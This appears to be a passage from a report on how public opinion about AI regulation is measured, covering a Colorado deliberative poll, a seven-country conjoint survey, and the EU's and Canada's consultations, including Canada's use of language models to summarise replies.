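According to Carnegie California, small-group methods can produce informed discussion, but they are less representative and reach fewer people. Gelauff and colleagues see software as a partial solution because it removes the cost of travel, venues and trained moderators. The platform hosted 3,028 people for another American event in October 2025, so technical capacity can't explain why only 52 Coloradans took part in this one. But organisers still have to recruit people and often pay them, and adding participants would not make the group representative if those who agreed to come still differed from the wider population.

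Software is a good substitute for a human moderator only if people deliberate as well without one. Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish trial that randomly assigned participants to meet in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Opinions changed by similar amounts in all three groups. A trial in Nepal in May 2025 mostly confirmed this under more difficult technical conditions. The prompts for quiet participants were missing during those months, so the Nepal result offers some reassurance about the Colorado exercise. However, similar average changes in opinion don't show that quiet people had an equal say.

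The people who agree to spend an evening or more discussing AI law are probably more interested in it than most. Meeting online makes taking part easier for carers and people who can't travel, but Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder for those without a quiet room or much confidence with computers. They suggest training and payments that participants could spend on childcare or a better internet connection. A poll about AI also risks missing the people most suspicious of the technology, who may avoid an event that software moderates. The difference-in-differences method removes any fixed gap between participants and controls, but it can't show how people who refused to come would have reacted to the arguments.

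What the briefing includes matters more here than in most surveys, because the software keeps returning participants to the briefing's arguments. The organisers say they check these arguments for balance in advance and let participants choose the questions for the experts. But an argument missing from the briefing will come up only if a participant or an expert thinks of it.

A simple description of the act can also mislead. In its summary, the lab writes that the act regulates predictive, decision-making algorithms "rather than generative AI systems". But the act defined high-risk systems by their use. It would have covered a chatbot that an employer used to rank applicants' CVs, if the ranking was a substantial factor in who got the job. If the briefing used the same description, participants were judging a narrower law than the one Colorado had passed.

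A more basic objection is that participants who have studied the law no longer resemble the public they are supposed to represent. Legislators must face voters who did not read the briefing. Fishkin answers that a single voter has little reason to study a complicated policy because one person has almost no influence on the outcome. He calls this rational ignorance. In a group of ten, each voice matters, so people make the effort. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, adds that AI policy is so complex and changes so quickly that everyday perspectives are hard to capture (Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*).

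Fishkin's argument justifies asking what people would think if they had reason to study the law, but the first questionnaire is a better measure of what they think now. The second questionnaire may not predict what voters would think after a public campaign, since many of them may hear only one side, like the respondents to the Chamber of Commerce's poll in California. A legislator would do best to look at both sets of answers. If support for a clause rises after discussion, it may be worth explaining the clause to voters, and if support falls, the clause may be vulnerable once opponents start to criticise it.

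Critics also ask whether anyone has to act on the results of a deliberation. DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* reports criticisms that AI companies set the agenda for the deliberations they run and aren't bound by the results. Stanford's lab has worked with Meta on several such events. The Colorado exercise avoided part of this problem because its agenda came from a public law, but the lab's summary mentions no promise from the legislature to respond to the results. In *Democracy in Practice*, Lukensmeyer supports public deliberation and finds that Americans are willing to take part, but she concludes that representativeness and accountability are essential and hard to achieve.

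### The law's replacement

In May 2025 Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the law, recommended delaying it by a year so that his office would not have to implement "a problematic law" (Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*). Legislators tried to rewrite it at a special session in August. According to Governing, they failed largely because they could not agree on how much liability developers and deployers should have for discriminatory decisions. They instead postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026. The participants in the Stanford exercise met soon afterwards, and the division of legal responsibility was one of the topics they discussed.

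That October, Polis set up a working group to find a compromise. The group met in private and published its draft, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (Colorado AI Policy Work Group, 2026), in March 2026. The legislature adopted the proposal "nearly verbatim", according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad support from both parties. Polis signed the new act, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and the 2024 act never took effect.

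The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. The table shows the main changes, based on a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) and two law firms' summaries, Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
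|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent it | No such duty, but existing discrimination laws apply |
| Risk programmes and yearly impact assessments | Required of deployers | Dropped |
| Disclosure and record-keeping | Required | Kept in narrower form |
| Small deployers | Exempt from some duties | No exemption |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, with 60 days for companies to fix a violation |

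The hospital in Denver would still have to tell applicants about its software, keep records and have a process for reviewing decisions. It would no longer have to look for discrimination in advance through a yearly assessment, so rejected applicants would bear more of the burden of noticing that something was wrong. Unlike a general poll about AI, a deliberative poll can show whether people would accept that exchange after hearing both sides.

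There is no direct evidence that Colorado's legislators received or cited the Stanford results. The clearest opportunity to use them was in the working group, which began in the same month as the exercise and wrote nearly all of the eventual law. The lab did reach other politicians on 9 December 2025, when it helped host a symposium on AI policy in Washington. Jay Obernolte and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress from California, spoke there. The day began with several surveys of public attitudes and possible regulations, according to Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *SPP Partners with Stanford, Hoover Institution on Future of AI Policy*. Neither that account nor the one by the Hoover Institution, a co-host, mentions the Colorado exercise.

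The new act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Federal officials have also pressed the state to narrow its rules further. The attorney general's office had until the end of 2026 to write the detailed regulations. Participants' views on yearly assessments are now of little use in Colorado, but their views on notices and appeals could still have informed those regulations.

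## One experiment in seven countries

Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, political scientists at Swedish universities, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026. They asked what AI regulation should be for, who should write it, and whether it should be national or international, which were broader questions than the ones Colorado was settling. The survey company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 adults in each country from its opt-in panels in December 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education. The study has no qualitative strand, so respondents could not explain their answers.

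Respondents' agreement that AI requires regulation averaged 5.28 on a seven-point scale. Country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, but that ranking may not mean much. Later in the survey, Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to differences in how people use rating scales. They therefore relied mainly on a conjoint experiment, in which people had to choose between options.

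### A choice between two proposals

In a conjoint experiment, people compare packages whose features the researchers vary at random. Earlier tests of ethical principles used the technique to compare AI systems, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg used it to compare ways of regulating AI. One of their tasks looked like this:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: to strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
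| Who develops the rules | government authorities | technology firms |
| Level | national | international |

Respondents picked the proposal they preferred and then rated each one from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Someone who wanted both safety and international rules couldn't have both, so the choice shows which mattered more to them.

Each respondent completed nine tasks, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, with the subjects in random order. A short text before each set described benefits and worries. Three features with two versions each make eight possible proposals, and the software never showed the same proposal twice in one task.

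Because of the randomisation, safety proposals listed a government as author about as often as a firm, and national rules about as often as international ones. If people chose safety proposals more often, the reason must be the stated purpose, not their other features.

### The marginal mean

The marginal mean of a feature is the share of proposals with that feature that respondents chose, averaged over all the other features. For safety, it is

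marginal mean = safety proposals chosen ÷ safety proposals shown

A feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50%, because respondents choose one proposal from each pair. The five tasks below are invented.

| Task | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safety, government, national | Innovation, firms, international | 1 |
| B | Innovation, government, international | Safety, firms, national | 2 |
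| C | Safety, firms, international | Innovation, government, national | 2 |
| D | Safety, government, international | Safety, firms, national | 1 |
| E | Innovation, firms, national | Innovation, government, international | 2 |

Respondents chose three of the five safety proposals in the table, so the marginal mean for safety is 60%. They chose two of the five innovation proposals, or 40%, so the gap is 20 points. They chose four of the five proposals with government authorship, so its marginal mean is 80%.

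Tasks D and E pull the figures for safety and innovation towards 50%, because the two proposals in each task have the same purpose, so purpose can't be the reason for choosing one over the other. In tasks A to C, where the purposes differed, the safety proposal was chosen two times out of three. The real experiment's figures were also pulled towards 50%, because the two proposals shared a purpose in about 43% of tasks. The published gap between safety and innovation is about 12 points, with marginal means of roughly 56% and 44%, so respondents must have chosen safety about 61% of the time when the purposes differed.

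### Results by country

Across the seven countries, the gap in favour of safety was about four times as large as the other two. The table shows each gap in percentage points. An asterisk marks a result that is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
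| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Brazilians leaned slightly towards rules written by technology firms. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference on that question. In their main text, Lundgren and Tallberg present China as the only country where the preference for safety was not statistically significant, but they acknowledge in their supplement that India's result was also not significant at the 5% level.

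China's gap has a margin of error of only 1.4 points, so the preference for safety there is small or close to zero. India's margin is about 3 points because the panel included few people with little education and some of them are weighted up to 17 times as heavily as an average respondent. The 2,060 Indian respondents give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 310, by the approximation for effective sample size given earlier.

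The bottom row counts each country about equally, although China and India have nearly four-fifths of the seven countries' combined population. Weighting by population would shrink the gap in favour of safety to about 5 points and widen the gap in favour of government to about the same size. Equal weighting is a reasonable way to summarise seven countries, but it doesn't show the average view of the people living in them.

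### Work, policing and war

The preference for safety hardly depended on the subject: it was 12 points for the workplace, 12 for policing and 14 for warfare. The other preferences varied more. Respondents had no clear preference between government and firms on workplace AI, but they favoured government by 4.6 points on policing and 3.4 on warfare. They favoured international rules by 5 points on warfare and about 2 on the other subjects. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people accept a larger role for firms in workplaces because firms run them, and want international rules for weapons because their effects cross borders. Both explanations are plausible, but a survey without open questions can't confirm them.

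The preference for government is also less stable than the table suggests. Compared with the first set of tasks, it was 4 points stronger in the second and 3 points stronger in the third. Since the overall gap is 2.9 points, the gap in the first set must have been less than 1 point, when respondents had read about only one use of AI. Differences between the uses can't explain this, because their order was random. Perhaps reading about several uses made people see more need for government, or repetition made them notice a feature they had skipped. The preference for safety showed no clear change.

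### Who wants safety most

Respondents preferred safety more strongly if they saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity, thought its consequences unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly. Left-right ideology made little difference. These results fit the idea that opinions about AI regulation depend on how dangerous people think the technology is. Lundgren and Tallberg infer that these opinions may change as people gain experience with AI.

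However, the researchers randomised the proposals, not people's perceptions of risk, so they can't show that perceived risk causes the preference. The comparison also pools all seven countries. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and cared least about safety, so part of the difference between optimists and pessimists may be a difference between China and the other six countries.

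The same problem is more serious for another of their findings. They compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 who had none of these. The elite group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker and its preference for government 8.6 points stronger. But 35% of the Chinese sample had high incomes, compared with 13% of the German, British and American samples. An elite group with many Chinese members would show the same pattern even if education and income made no difference within any country. Repeating the comparison within each country would show whether they do make a difference.

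### Averages, majorities and mistakes

A marginal mean of 56% doesn't mean that 56% of people prefer safety, or even that a majority do. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showed that averages from conjoint experiments can point the opposite way from the majority's preference, because they combine how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it.

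An invented example, modelled on a five-voter table in *Conjoint Controversy* (Imai 2020), shows how safety can have a marginal mean above 50% even though most people prefer innovation when everything else is equal. Three of the five people care mainly about having the government write the rules, and they prefer innovation to safety when two proposals have the same author. The other two put safety first, and they prefer firms to write the rules when two proposals have the same purpose. Each proposal combines one author with one purpose, so there are four possible proposals and six possible pairs. Each of the first three people chooses a safety proposal in two of the six pairs, and each of the other two does so in five. That makes 16 safety choices out of 30, a marginal mean of 53%.

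Lundgren and Tallberg could use the data they already have to check whether this happened. In about one task in seven, or some 18,000 tasks, the two proposals would have differed only in purpose. The share of respondents choosing safety in those tasks would estimate much more directly how many people prefer it. The average is still useful, since politicians need to know how much voters care as well as which side they are on. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* defends such averages as a tool for studying elections.

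Respondents also make mistakes. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight published experiments in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* and found that people who saw an identical task twice picked the same option about 75% of the time. If mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions, an error rate of e produces agreement of (1 − e)² + e², so 75% agreement implies that about 15% of choices are wrong. The correction for these mistakes is the same as for a language model's coding errors, with a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 15%.

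If the same error rate applied here, the 61% for safety would become (0.61 − 0.15) ÷ 0.70, or about 66%. The real error rate is unknown because Lundgren and Tallberg did not repeat a task. About 39% of their respondents failed an attention check that required them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" as news sources, whatever they really used. Those who passed had slightly stronger preferences, which suggests that carelessness shrank the measured gaps rather than creating them.

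### Is regulation out of step with citizens?

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the way countries now govern AI is "systematically misaligned with citizen demand". The most popular combination was safety, government and international rules, which they match to the European Union's AI Act. The least popular was innovation, firms and national rules, which they match to the current American approach.

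The claim is most convincing for the United States. American respondents clearly preferred safety to innovation, and by their account the American government emphasises innovation. But Americans were almost evenly split between national and international rules, so a national approach does not go against their views.

The claim is weaker for China. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and they preferred government authorship more strongly than respondents in any other country. Lundgren and Tallberg write that China's approach diverges from citizens' preferences on the level of regulation, but that is true only of the average across the seven countries. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to choose against the state in a survey, but the published figures contain no evidence that they want what the pooled average favours.

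"Misaligned" also suggests stronger opposition than respondents expressed. On the scale from 1 to 7, the average rating implied by the model is about 4.8 for the most popular combination and about 4.5 for the least popular, both on the supportive side of the midpoint. People who prefer one approach may still find the other acceptable, and the survey did not measure satisfaction with their own country's rules.

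An average preference for "safety" also doesn't show which law people would support. Governor Newsom vetoed one California AI safety bill and signed another with lighter duties a year later. A respondent who picked safety in all nine tasks might have supported either bill, or might have wanted to ban certain uses of AI. The proposals left out penalties, costs and which companies the rules would cover. They also presented safety and innovation as alternatives, while many real laws list both as aims.

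For *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (2022), Ehret asked 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China in 2019 which of two algorithms they would prohibit. The descriptions included specific features, such as collecting data without consent or putting the respondent's own job at risk, so the answers would be more useful to a legislator than answers about safety in general. However, the samples were small, and the Indian respondents were mostly urban, educated men. Ehret found considerable differences between countries in how people weighed ethical features against economic ones, which is another reason not to base national policy on a pooled average.

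### What "international" leaves out

"International level" could mean a treaty led by the United Nations or rules drafted in Washington or Beijing. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, separated some of these possibilities in a conjoint experiment with 45,135 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China. The proposed agreements varied in who wrote them, whether 40, 80, 120 or 160 countries joined, how countries would enforce them and which risk they covered. In preliminary results from summer 2024, respondents preferred broad participation, leadership by the United Nations and some form of enforcement.

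Who leads probably matters most in the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement would count for most. Li's *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (2025) reports parallel surveys in which Americans and Chinese each trusted their own government most on AI governance and the rival government least. An American who pictures a Chinese official drafting the rules may reject an "international" proposal but accept the same proposal from a group of allies. Fathom's *AI Governance* also reports that Americans' support for international coordination on very advanced AI drops sharply when they are told that the United States would give up control. Lundgren and Tallberg's near-even American result could therefore conceal strong support for some agreements and strong opposition to others.

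### Do the words mean the same everywhere?

Comparing countries also assumes that the same question means the same thing in each. Lundgren and Tallberg wrote their questionnaire in English and had professionals translate it into each country's official languages. They also made the competing options similar in length and tone. But these precautions can't show what people pictured when they read "people's safety".

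Even an accurate translation can change what a question suggests. The German *Sicherheit*, the Portuguese *segurança* and the Chinese *anquan* all cover both "safety" and "security". In the tasks on policing, these words could make respondents think of protection from crime, which is one of the promised benefits of police AI. The words "against AI harms" should make that reading less likely, though some respondents may have skimmed past them. "Technology firms" could also mean different things in a country where the state closely supervises companies and in one where companies often fight the government in court.

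In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Mohammad Tahaei and colleagues argue that researchers check for such problems too rarely. They reviewed 44 papers on AI surveys and found that 38 mentioned no testing of the questions before the main study. Eleven had no author affiliated with a country where the research took place. The review covered two journals and one publisher's conference papers, mostly from a two-year period, so the figures may not apply to commercial pollsters. Some authors may also have tested their questions without saying so.

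Tahaei and colleagues based their argument partly on their own pilot survey, which 282 people in Australia, Chile, Israel, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States completed in 2023. Before launching it, they discussed the questions in interviews with people who had lived most of their lives in countries the researchers did not know well. The survey asked respondents for a "story" about AI that they had heard from someone else, and the researchers learned that in Japan the word could suggest either a factual event or a rumour. They also learned from an Australian discussion that a question on ethnic origin could be especially important for recognising Indigenous identity. The researchers write that they would have missed these points without the interviews.

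They also question the concepts behind the wording. Ideas of "risk" and "benefit" depend on local values, and asking how AI could benefit someone or put them at risk assumes that consequences are what matters. A researcher could instead ask what rules AI should follow, or what a "generous" AI would be like. The same criticism applies to asking people to choose between safety and innovation. A person who thinks it wrong for a machine to decide to kill, however few people it harms by mistake, can't express that view by choosing either one.

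This evidence shows that misunderstandings happen, but it doesn't measure how much they change results. Tahaei and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot was entirely in English, so it couldn't compare translations. Its clearest examples concern ordinary questionnaire terms more than ethical ones. The pilot gives no reason to dismiss the 22-point preference for safety in Britain, but it is a reason for caution in saying that the British value safety more than Indians do, because part of that difference could come from the wording.

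### Interviews before translation

Cognitive interviews could show whether the difference comes from the wording. Before finalizing the English text, researchers could interview about 15 people in each country, from different regions and levels of education, in their own languages. An interviewer would first ask what harm from AI the person worries about and who should prevent it, without using any words from the questionnaire. The person would then work through a sample task aloud and describe the law they imagined when choosing "safety".

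Researchers who speak the languages could code the answers with a shared codebook and compare them. Suppose most Germans pictured protection of personal data, while most Indians pictured protection from online fraud. The two groups would then be choosing different policies under the same label. A better translation wouldn't help, but the researchers could replace "safety" with a specific duty, such as "companies must test AI systems before selling them", and interview a few more people to check that the translation worked.

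However, a question adapted too closely to each country no longer supports comparisons. Tahaei and colleagues raise this problem but don't claim to resolve it. One compromise is to keep the general wording for a random half of each national sample and ask the other half about the specific duty. If the gap between Britain and India stayed about the same under both wordings, the word "safety" probably wouldn't explain it. If the gap largely disappeared under the specific wording, it probably had more to do with what people thought the word meant than with how much they valued safety.

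## Government consultations in the European Union and Canada

Governments planning new rules often publish their ideas and invite anyone to comment. Such a consultation can closely resemble a mixed-methods survey, with tick-box questions, spaces for free text and the option of attaching a longer position paper. But respondents select themselves instead of being sampled, and they include companies, trade associations and campaign groups as well as individuals.

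Few people usually take part in government consultations on AI. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) counted 510 submissions in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia, where over half came from academics. They concluded that officials did not appear responsive to the comments they received. The European Commission's 2020 consultation and Canada's in 2025 drew more replies. The Commission's preceded a draft law and Canada's a national strategy, so we can compare what respondents asked for with what followed.

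### Why the percentages don't measure public opinion

Self-selection can make the replies to a consultation unrepresentative of the public. In an invented example, the government of a country with one million adults consults them on whether AI companies should have to pay artists for using their work. Artists make up 5% of the public but send half of the 2,000 replies, because their income is at stake.

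| | Share of the public | Replies | Want payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists | 5% | 1,000 | 90% |
| Everyone else | 95% | 1,000 | 40% |

Of the 2,000 replies, 1,300 (65%) favour payment. Among the public, the figure is 42.5% (0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 40%). Artists were 19 times as likely to reply as anyone else, so the consultation shows a clear majority for a policy that most people don't support.

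Officials could weight the replies by counting each artist's as 0.1 and every other reply as 1.9. That would give the right answer here, but only because the people who replied think like the rest of their group. Suppose that, outside the arts, supporters of payment were twice as likely to reply as opponents. Then 57% of the non-artists' replies would favour payment, the weighted result would be 59%, and officials couldn't tell from the replies alone that it was wrong.

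Replies from organisations make the percentages even harder to interpret, because a reply from a trade association with thousands of member companies counts the same as a reply from one person.

### The Commission's questions about AI law

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published a White Paper on AI in February 2020. The paper proposed binding requirements for "high-risk" AI and suggested a voluntary label for the rest. The consultation on it ran from 19 February to 14 June. The questionnaire had 60 questions, 42 of them with fixed answers, according to *Of Hypothesis and Facts* (Grozdanovski and De Cooman, 2022), a legal analysis of the replies.

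The European Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020) reports 1,215 replies to the questionnaire, 84% of them from EU countries, and over 400 position papers. The Commission's *Harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), the proposal for the AI Act, breaks the replies down into 406 from individuals, 352 from companies and business associations, 160 from civil society groups, 152 from academic and research institutions, 73 from public authorities and 72 from others.

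On the central question, 42% of respondents wanted a new law, 33% thought existing laws might have gaps, and 3% thought existing laws were sufficient. The rest had no opinion or chose "other". Groups of respondents disagreed sharply, so the overall figures depend heavily on who replied.

| | New law needed | Limit new duties to high-risk AI | Ban remote biometric identification in public spaces |
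|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 42% | 43% | 28% |
| Citizens | 56% | 39% | 55% |
| Business and industry | 19% | 55% | 4% |

Remote biometric identification means picking individuals out of a crowd by their face, voice or way of walking. Among businesses, 41% of small and medium-sized companies wanted a new law, compared with 11% of large ones.

Respondents favored limiting new duties to high-risk AI by 43% to 31%. A chart in the Commission's report reverses these figures, probably because its labels are swapped. Grozdanovski and De Cooman also found more support than opposition, by 38% to 27%. Their percentages are lower because they include people who skipped the question in the total, while the Commission usually leaves them out.

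That choice matters much more for another question. The Commission reports that 59% of answers supported its definition of high-risk AI, but only 449 people answered, so the supporters numbered about 265, or 22% of all respondents. Those who skipped the question may have had no objection, or may have found the definition too technical to judge.

The written comments sometimes differed from the tick-box answers. Half of respondents believed in voluntary labels for lower-risk AI and 34% did not, yet the comments were mostly negative. Some respondents distrusted self-regulation, some worried about the cost, and others thought labels would favour big companies that could afford them. One likely explanation is that people who liked the idea ticked the box without commenting, while those with objections explained them. The Commission could have tested this by comparing each person's comment with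 the box they had ticked, but it did not.

### From the replies to the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, ten months after the consultation closed. In the meantime it had published an outline of its plans, which drew about 130 more comments, and compared five options:

1. a voluntary label
2. separate rules for particular sectors
3. one law with binding requirements for high-risk AI
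4. the same law, plus voluntary codes of conduct for other AI
5. binding requirements for all AI.

The proposal followed the fourth option. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) cites the consultation as support for a legal framework, along with requests from the European Parliament and national leaders. Only 42% had asked for a new law in the consultation. The description is reasonable if it also counts everyone who saw a gap in existing law, but lawmakers could also have filled gaps by amending existing laws.

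One criticism from the consultation matches a change in the proposal. The White Paper had divided AI into high-risk systems and everything else. Academics and civil society groups called this too simple, and some groups wanted more levels of risk. Civil society groups also wanted to ban some uses outright, including systems that manipulate people. The proposal had four levels of risk, the highest of which covered banned uses, such as AI that manipulates people subliminally in ways likely to harm them. The consultation was probably not the only cause of the change, because some respondents were repeating a scheme from Germany's Data Ethics Commission that the European Commission could have read anyway.

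The decision to limit new requirements to high-risk AI is weaker evidence that the consultation influenced policy. More respondents supported the limit than opposed it, but it was already in the White Paper, so the replies could only confirm it.

Grozdanovski and De Cooman report relative consensus in the free-text answers that rules should differ by sector. This was the clearest finding that the Commission set aside. It considered sector-specific rules as its second option but chose a single law. As some concession to the idea, its proposal lists high-risk uses by area, including education, recruitment and border control. Some citizens also wanted a general ban on remote biometric identification, but the proposal banned only live use by police in public spaces, with exceptions such as searches for missing children.

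Grozdanovski and De Cooman conclude that the proposal rested mainly on a strategy the Commission already had, rather than the evidence it had gathered. The timing of the high-risk limit supports this conclusion. However, a consultation mostly gathers evidence of what people want. It can't show how often hiring software discriminates, for example, so the Commission could have good reasons to reject a popular suggestion, though it would then owe respondents an explanation.

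### Canada's 30-day consultation

Canada's consultation was about a strategy for the whole AI economy, including regulation. The ministry Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) ran it from 1 to 31 October 2025. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports more than 11,300 respondents and 64,600 answers to 26 questions, an average of about six answers per respondent and 2,500 per question.

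Individuals made up 83% of respondents. Most respondents didn't state their age or location, and those who did were not representative of Canada's population. Of the 3,146 people who gave their age group, 5% were 65 or older, compared with nearly a fifth of Canadians. Of those who named their organisation's location, 7.6% were in Quebec, which has over a fifth of the population.

All 26 questions were open-ended. Ten were about adopting AI, selling it and helping Canadian AI companies grow, and three were about safety and public trust. One asked what support would make Canadian companies "own the podium". None asked whether Canada should speed up the use of AI, so people who thought it shouldn't had to say so in answer to a question about how to do it.

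The process drew criticism from the start. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, argues that short deadlines favour people with time and resources over small businesses and community groups. ISED had appointed an expert task force that at first had no Black members, despite the risk of racial bias in AI. It added a Black law student after protests. Attard-Frost, in *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, reports that more than 150 people and organisations signed an open letter asking for more time, a more equitable task force and a rewritten questionnaire. Some critics boycotted the consultation and set up their own, the People's Consultation on AI.

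### Using AI to summarise the answers

In December 2025 Evan Solomon, the AI minister, confirmed that the government was using AI to translate and summarise the comments, as reported in meadowlakeNOW's *Ottawa using AI to review public comments on its national AI strategy* (2025). ISED used survey software and four language models, made by Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes, and staff checked the work at several stages. The system also produced summaries, and ISED used some of that text directly in its report.

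ISED says that this saved months and that the system sorted at least 90% of responses correctly, but it doesn't explain how it measured accuracy. A 10% error rate would mean about 6,500 answers in the wrong category. Random mistakes on that scale might hardly affect the main themes, but rare views could still be badly misrepresented. If the system sorted 92% of ordinary answers correctly but only half of the most unusual 5%, its overall accuracy would still be about 90%. ISED consulted outside researchers, who suggested a way to look for minority opinions, but it published no separate accuracy figures for those opinions.

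The Canadian government published its summary on 2 February 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026). The summary describes what respondents "strongly emphasized" or worried about, but almost never how many held a view. Journalists tried to fill this gap by searching the answers for keywords. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* reports that words about economic growth appeared in about 35% of entries, ethical harms in 32%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%, though elsewhere it gives the figure for harms as 34.6%. BetaKit concludes that Canadians are as concerned about harms as they are excited about economic benefits. But a keyword search can't distinguish someone who wants more investment in AI from someone who calls it a waste of money, and respondents were often repeating words from the questions.

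In *An Illusion of Consensus*, law professor Michael Geist (2026) tested the official summary in another way, by giving the task force's 32 reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asking for the main themes and disagreements. The results showed that experts disagreed about regulation. Some wanted quick action, while others warned that broad rules would slow AI's use and hurt Canadian firms. Geist found that the official summary had largely obscured this disagreement. His method has the same weakness as the government's, since AI summaries depend on the instructions, and asking for disagreements made the tools more likely to report them. It also can't show whether AI models or officials removed the disagreement from the official summary.

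Even so, outsiders can compare both summaries with the originals, because ISED published the experts' reports and the public's answers. Scassa praises this openness, which allowed Geist and BetaKit to do their checks. She is more critical of how the summary treats regulation. Its main text mentions calls for "strict regulation" and penalties, but its conclusion bases public trust on transparency, certification, audits and education. In her view, these amount to self-regulation unless a legal framework backs them. The conclusion does mention strict liability laws, but only as a security measure.

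### What the Canadian strategy adopted

The government launched its strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. Solomon wrote in his foreword to ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) that the strategy "reflects their voices", referring to everyone consulted. The table compares some of the requests in the summary with the strategy's commitments.

| Respondents asked for | The strategy promises |
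|---|---|
| AI education for everyone | Free basic training for all Canadians |
| Computing power under Canadian control | A world-leading supercomputer by 2031 |
| Stronger privacy protection | A new consumer privacy law |
| Certification based on risk | A programme to certify trustworthy AI products |
| Independent audits | $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, partly to evaluate AI models |
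| Consent and payment for artists | $50 million to help artists use AI "on their own terms" |

The first four commitments are close to the requests, but the last two are not. Evaluations by a government institute could serve some of the purpose of audits, but the strategy's chapter on safety doesn't require companies to undergo them. Helping artists use AI is also very different from making AI companies ask for the artists' permission.

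The consultation may have had little influence on some of the matches. For example, an earlier government had already tried to update privacy law. Solomon's foreword names no commitment that the replies added or changed. It therefore falls short of even basic consultation on the scale that Aaronson and Moreno use, which comes from an association of public participation specialists. On that scale, basic consultation includes telling people how their input influenced the decision.

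The strategy's main economic goal is also in tension with the replies. The government wants to raise the share of businesses using AI from about 12% to 60% by 2034, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026). ISED's summary describes widespread concern among respondents about premature deployment, and they urged the government to be cautious. This doesn't prove that the target goes against public opinion, because the respondents weren't a sample of the public. For what Canadians think, the strategy cites a survey in which 34% considered AI good for society and 36% considered it harmful. Using a survey was sensible, since the consultation couldn't have supplied those figures.

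Much of the strategy still has to become law. Baxter (2026), in *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy*, called it "light on timelines and details", and other news reports noted that it contained little on safety. AI Governance Tracker's *Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada* lists a privacy bill, C-36, introduced in the House of Commons after the launch. Respondents who asked for stronger privacy rights could compare their replies with the bill's clauses, which would be a better test of their influence than promises in the strategy.

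### Organised campaigns and copied replies

A campaign group can write a model reply and ask its supporters to send it. Neither the Commission's report nor ISED's summary explains how analysts dealt with such replies. A typical method has three steps:

1. Remove capital letters and punctuation, then find identical texts.
2. Find near-copies by dividing the number of phrases two replies share by the number of different phrases in both together. If each reply has 100 phrases and they share 80, the similarity is 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67. Analysts choose a cut-off and read the pairs close to it.
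3. Analyse the shared text once, record how many people sent it, and read anything that individual senders added.

Analysts should publish consultation results both with and without copies of model letters. Deleting the copies would be a mistake, because someone who sends a model letter may care about the issue as much as someone who writes their own. But counting each copy as an independent reply lets the group with the longest mailing list decide the result. Suppose a consultation gets 1,000 replies, of which 600 are copies of a letter opposing a law. If 100 of the other 400 also oppose it, opposition is 70% with the copies and 25% without them.

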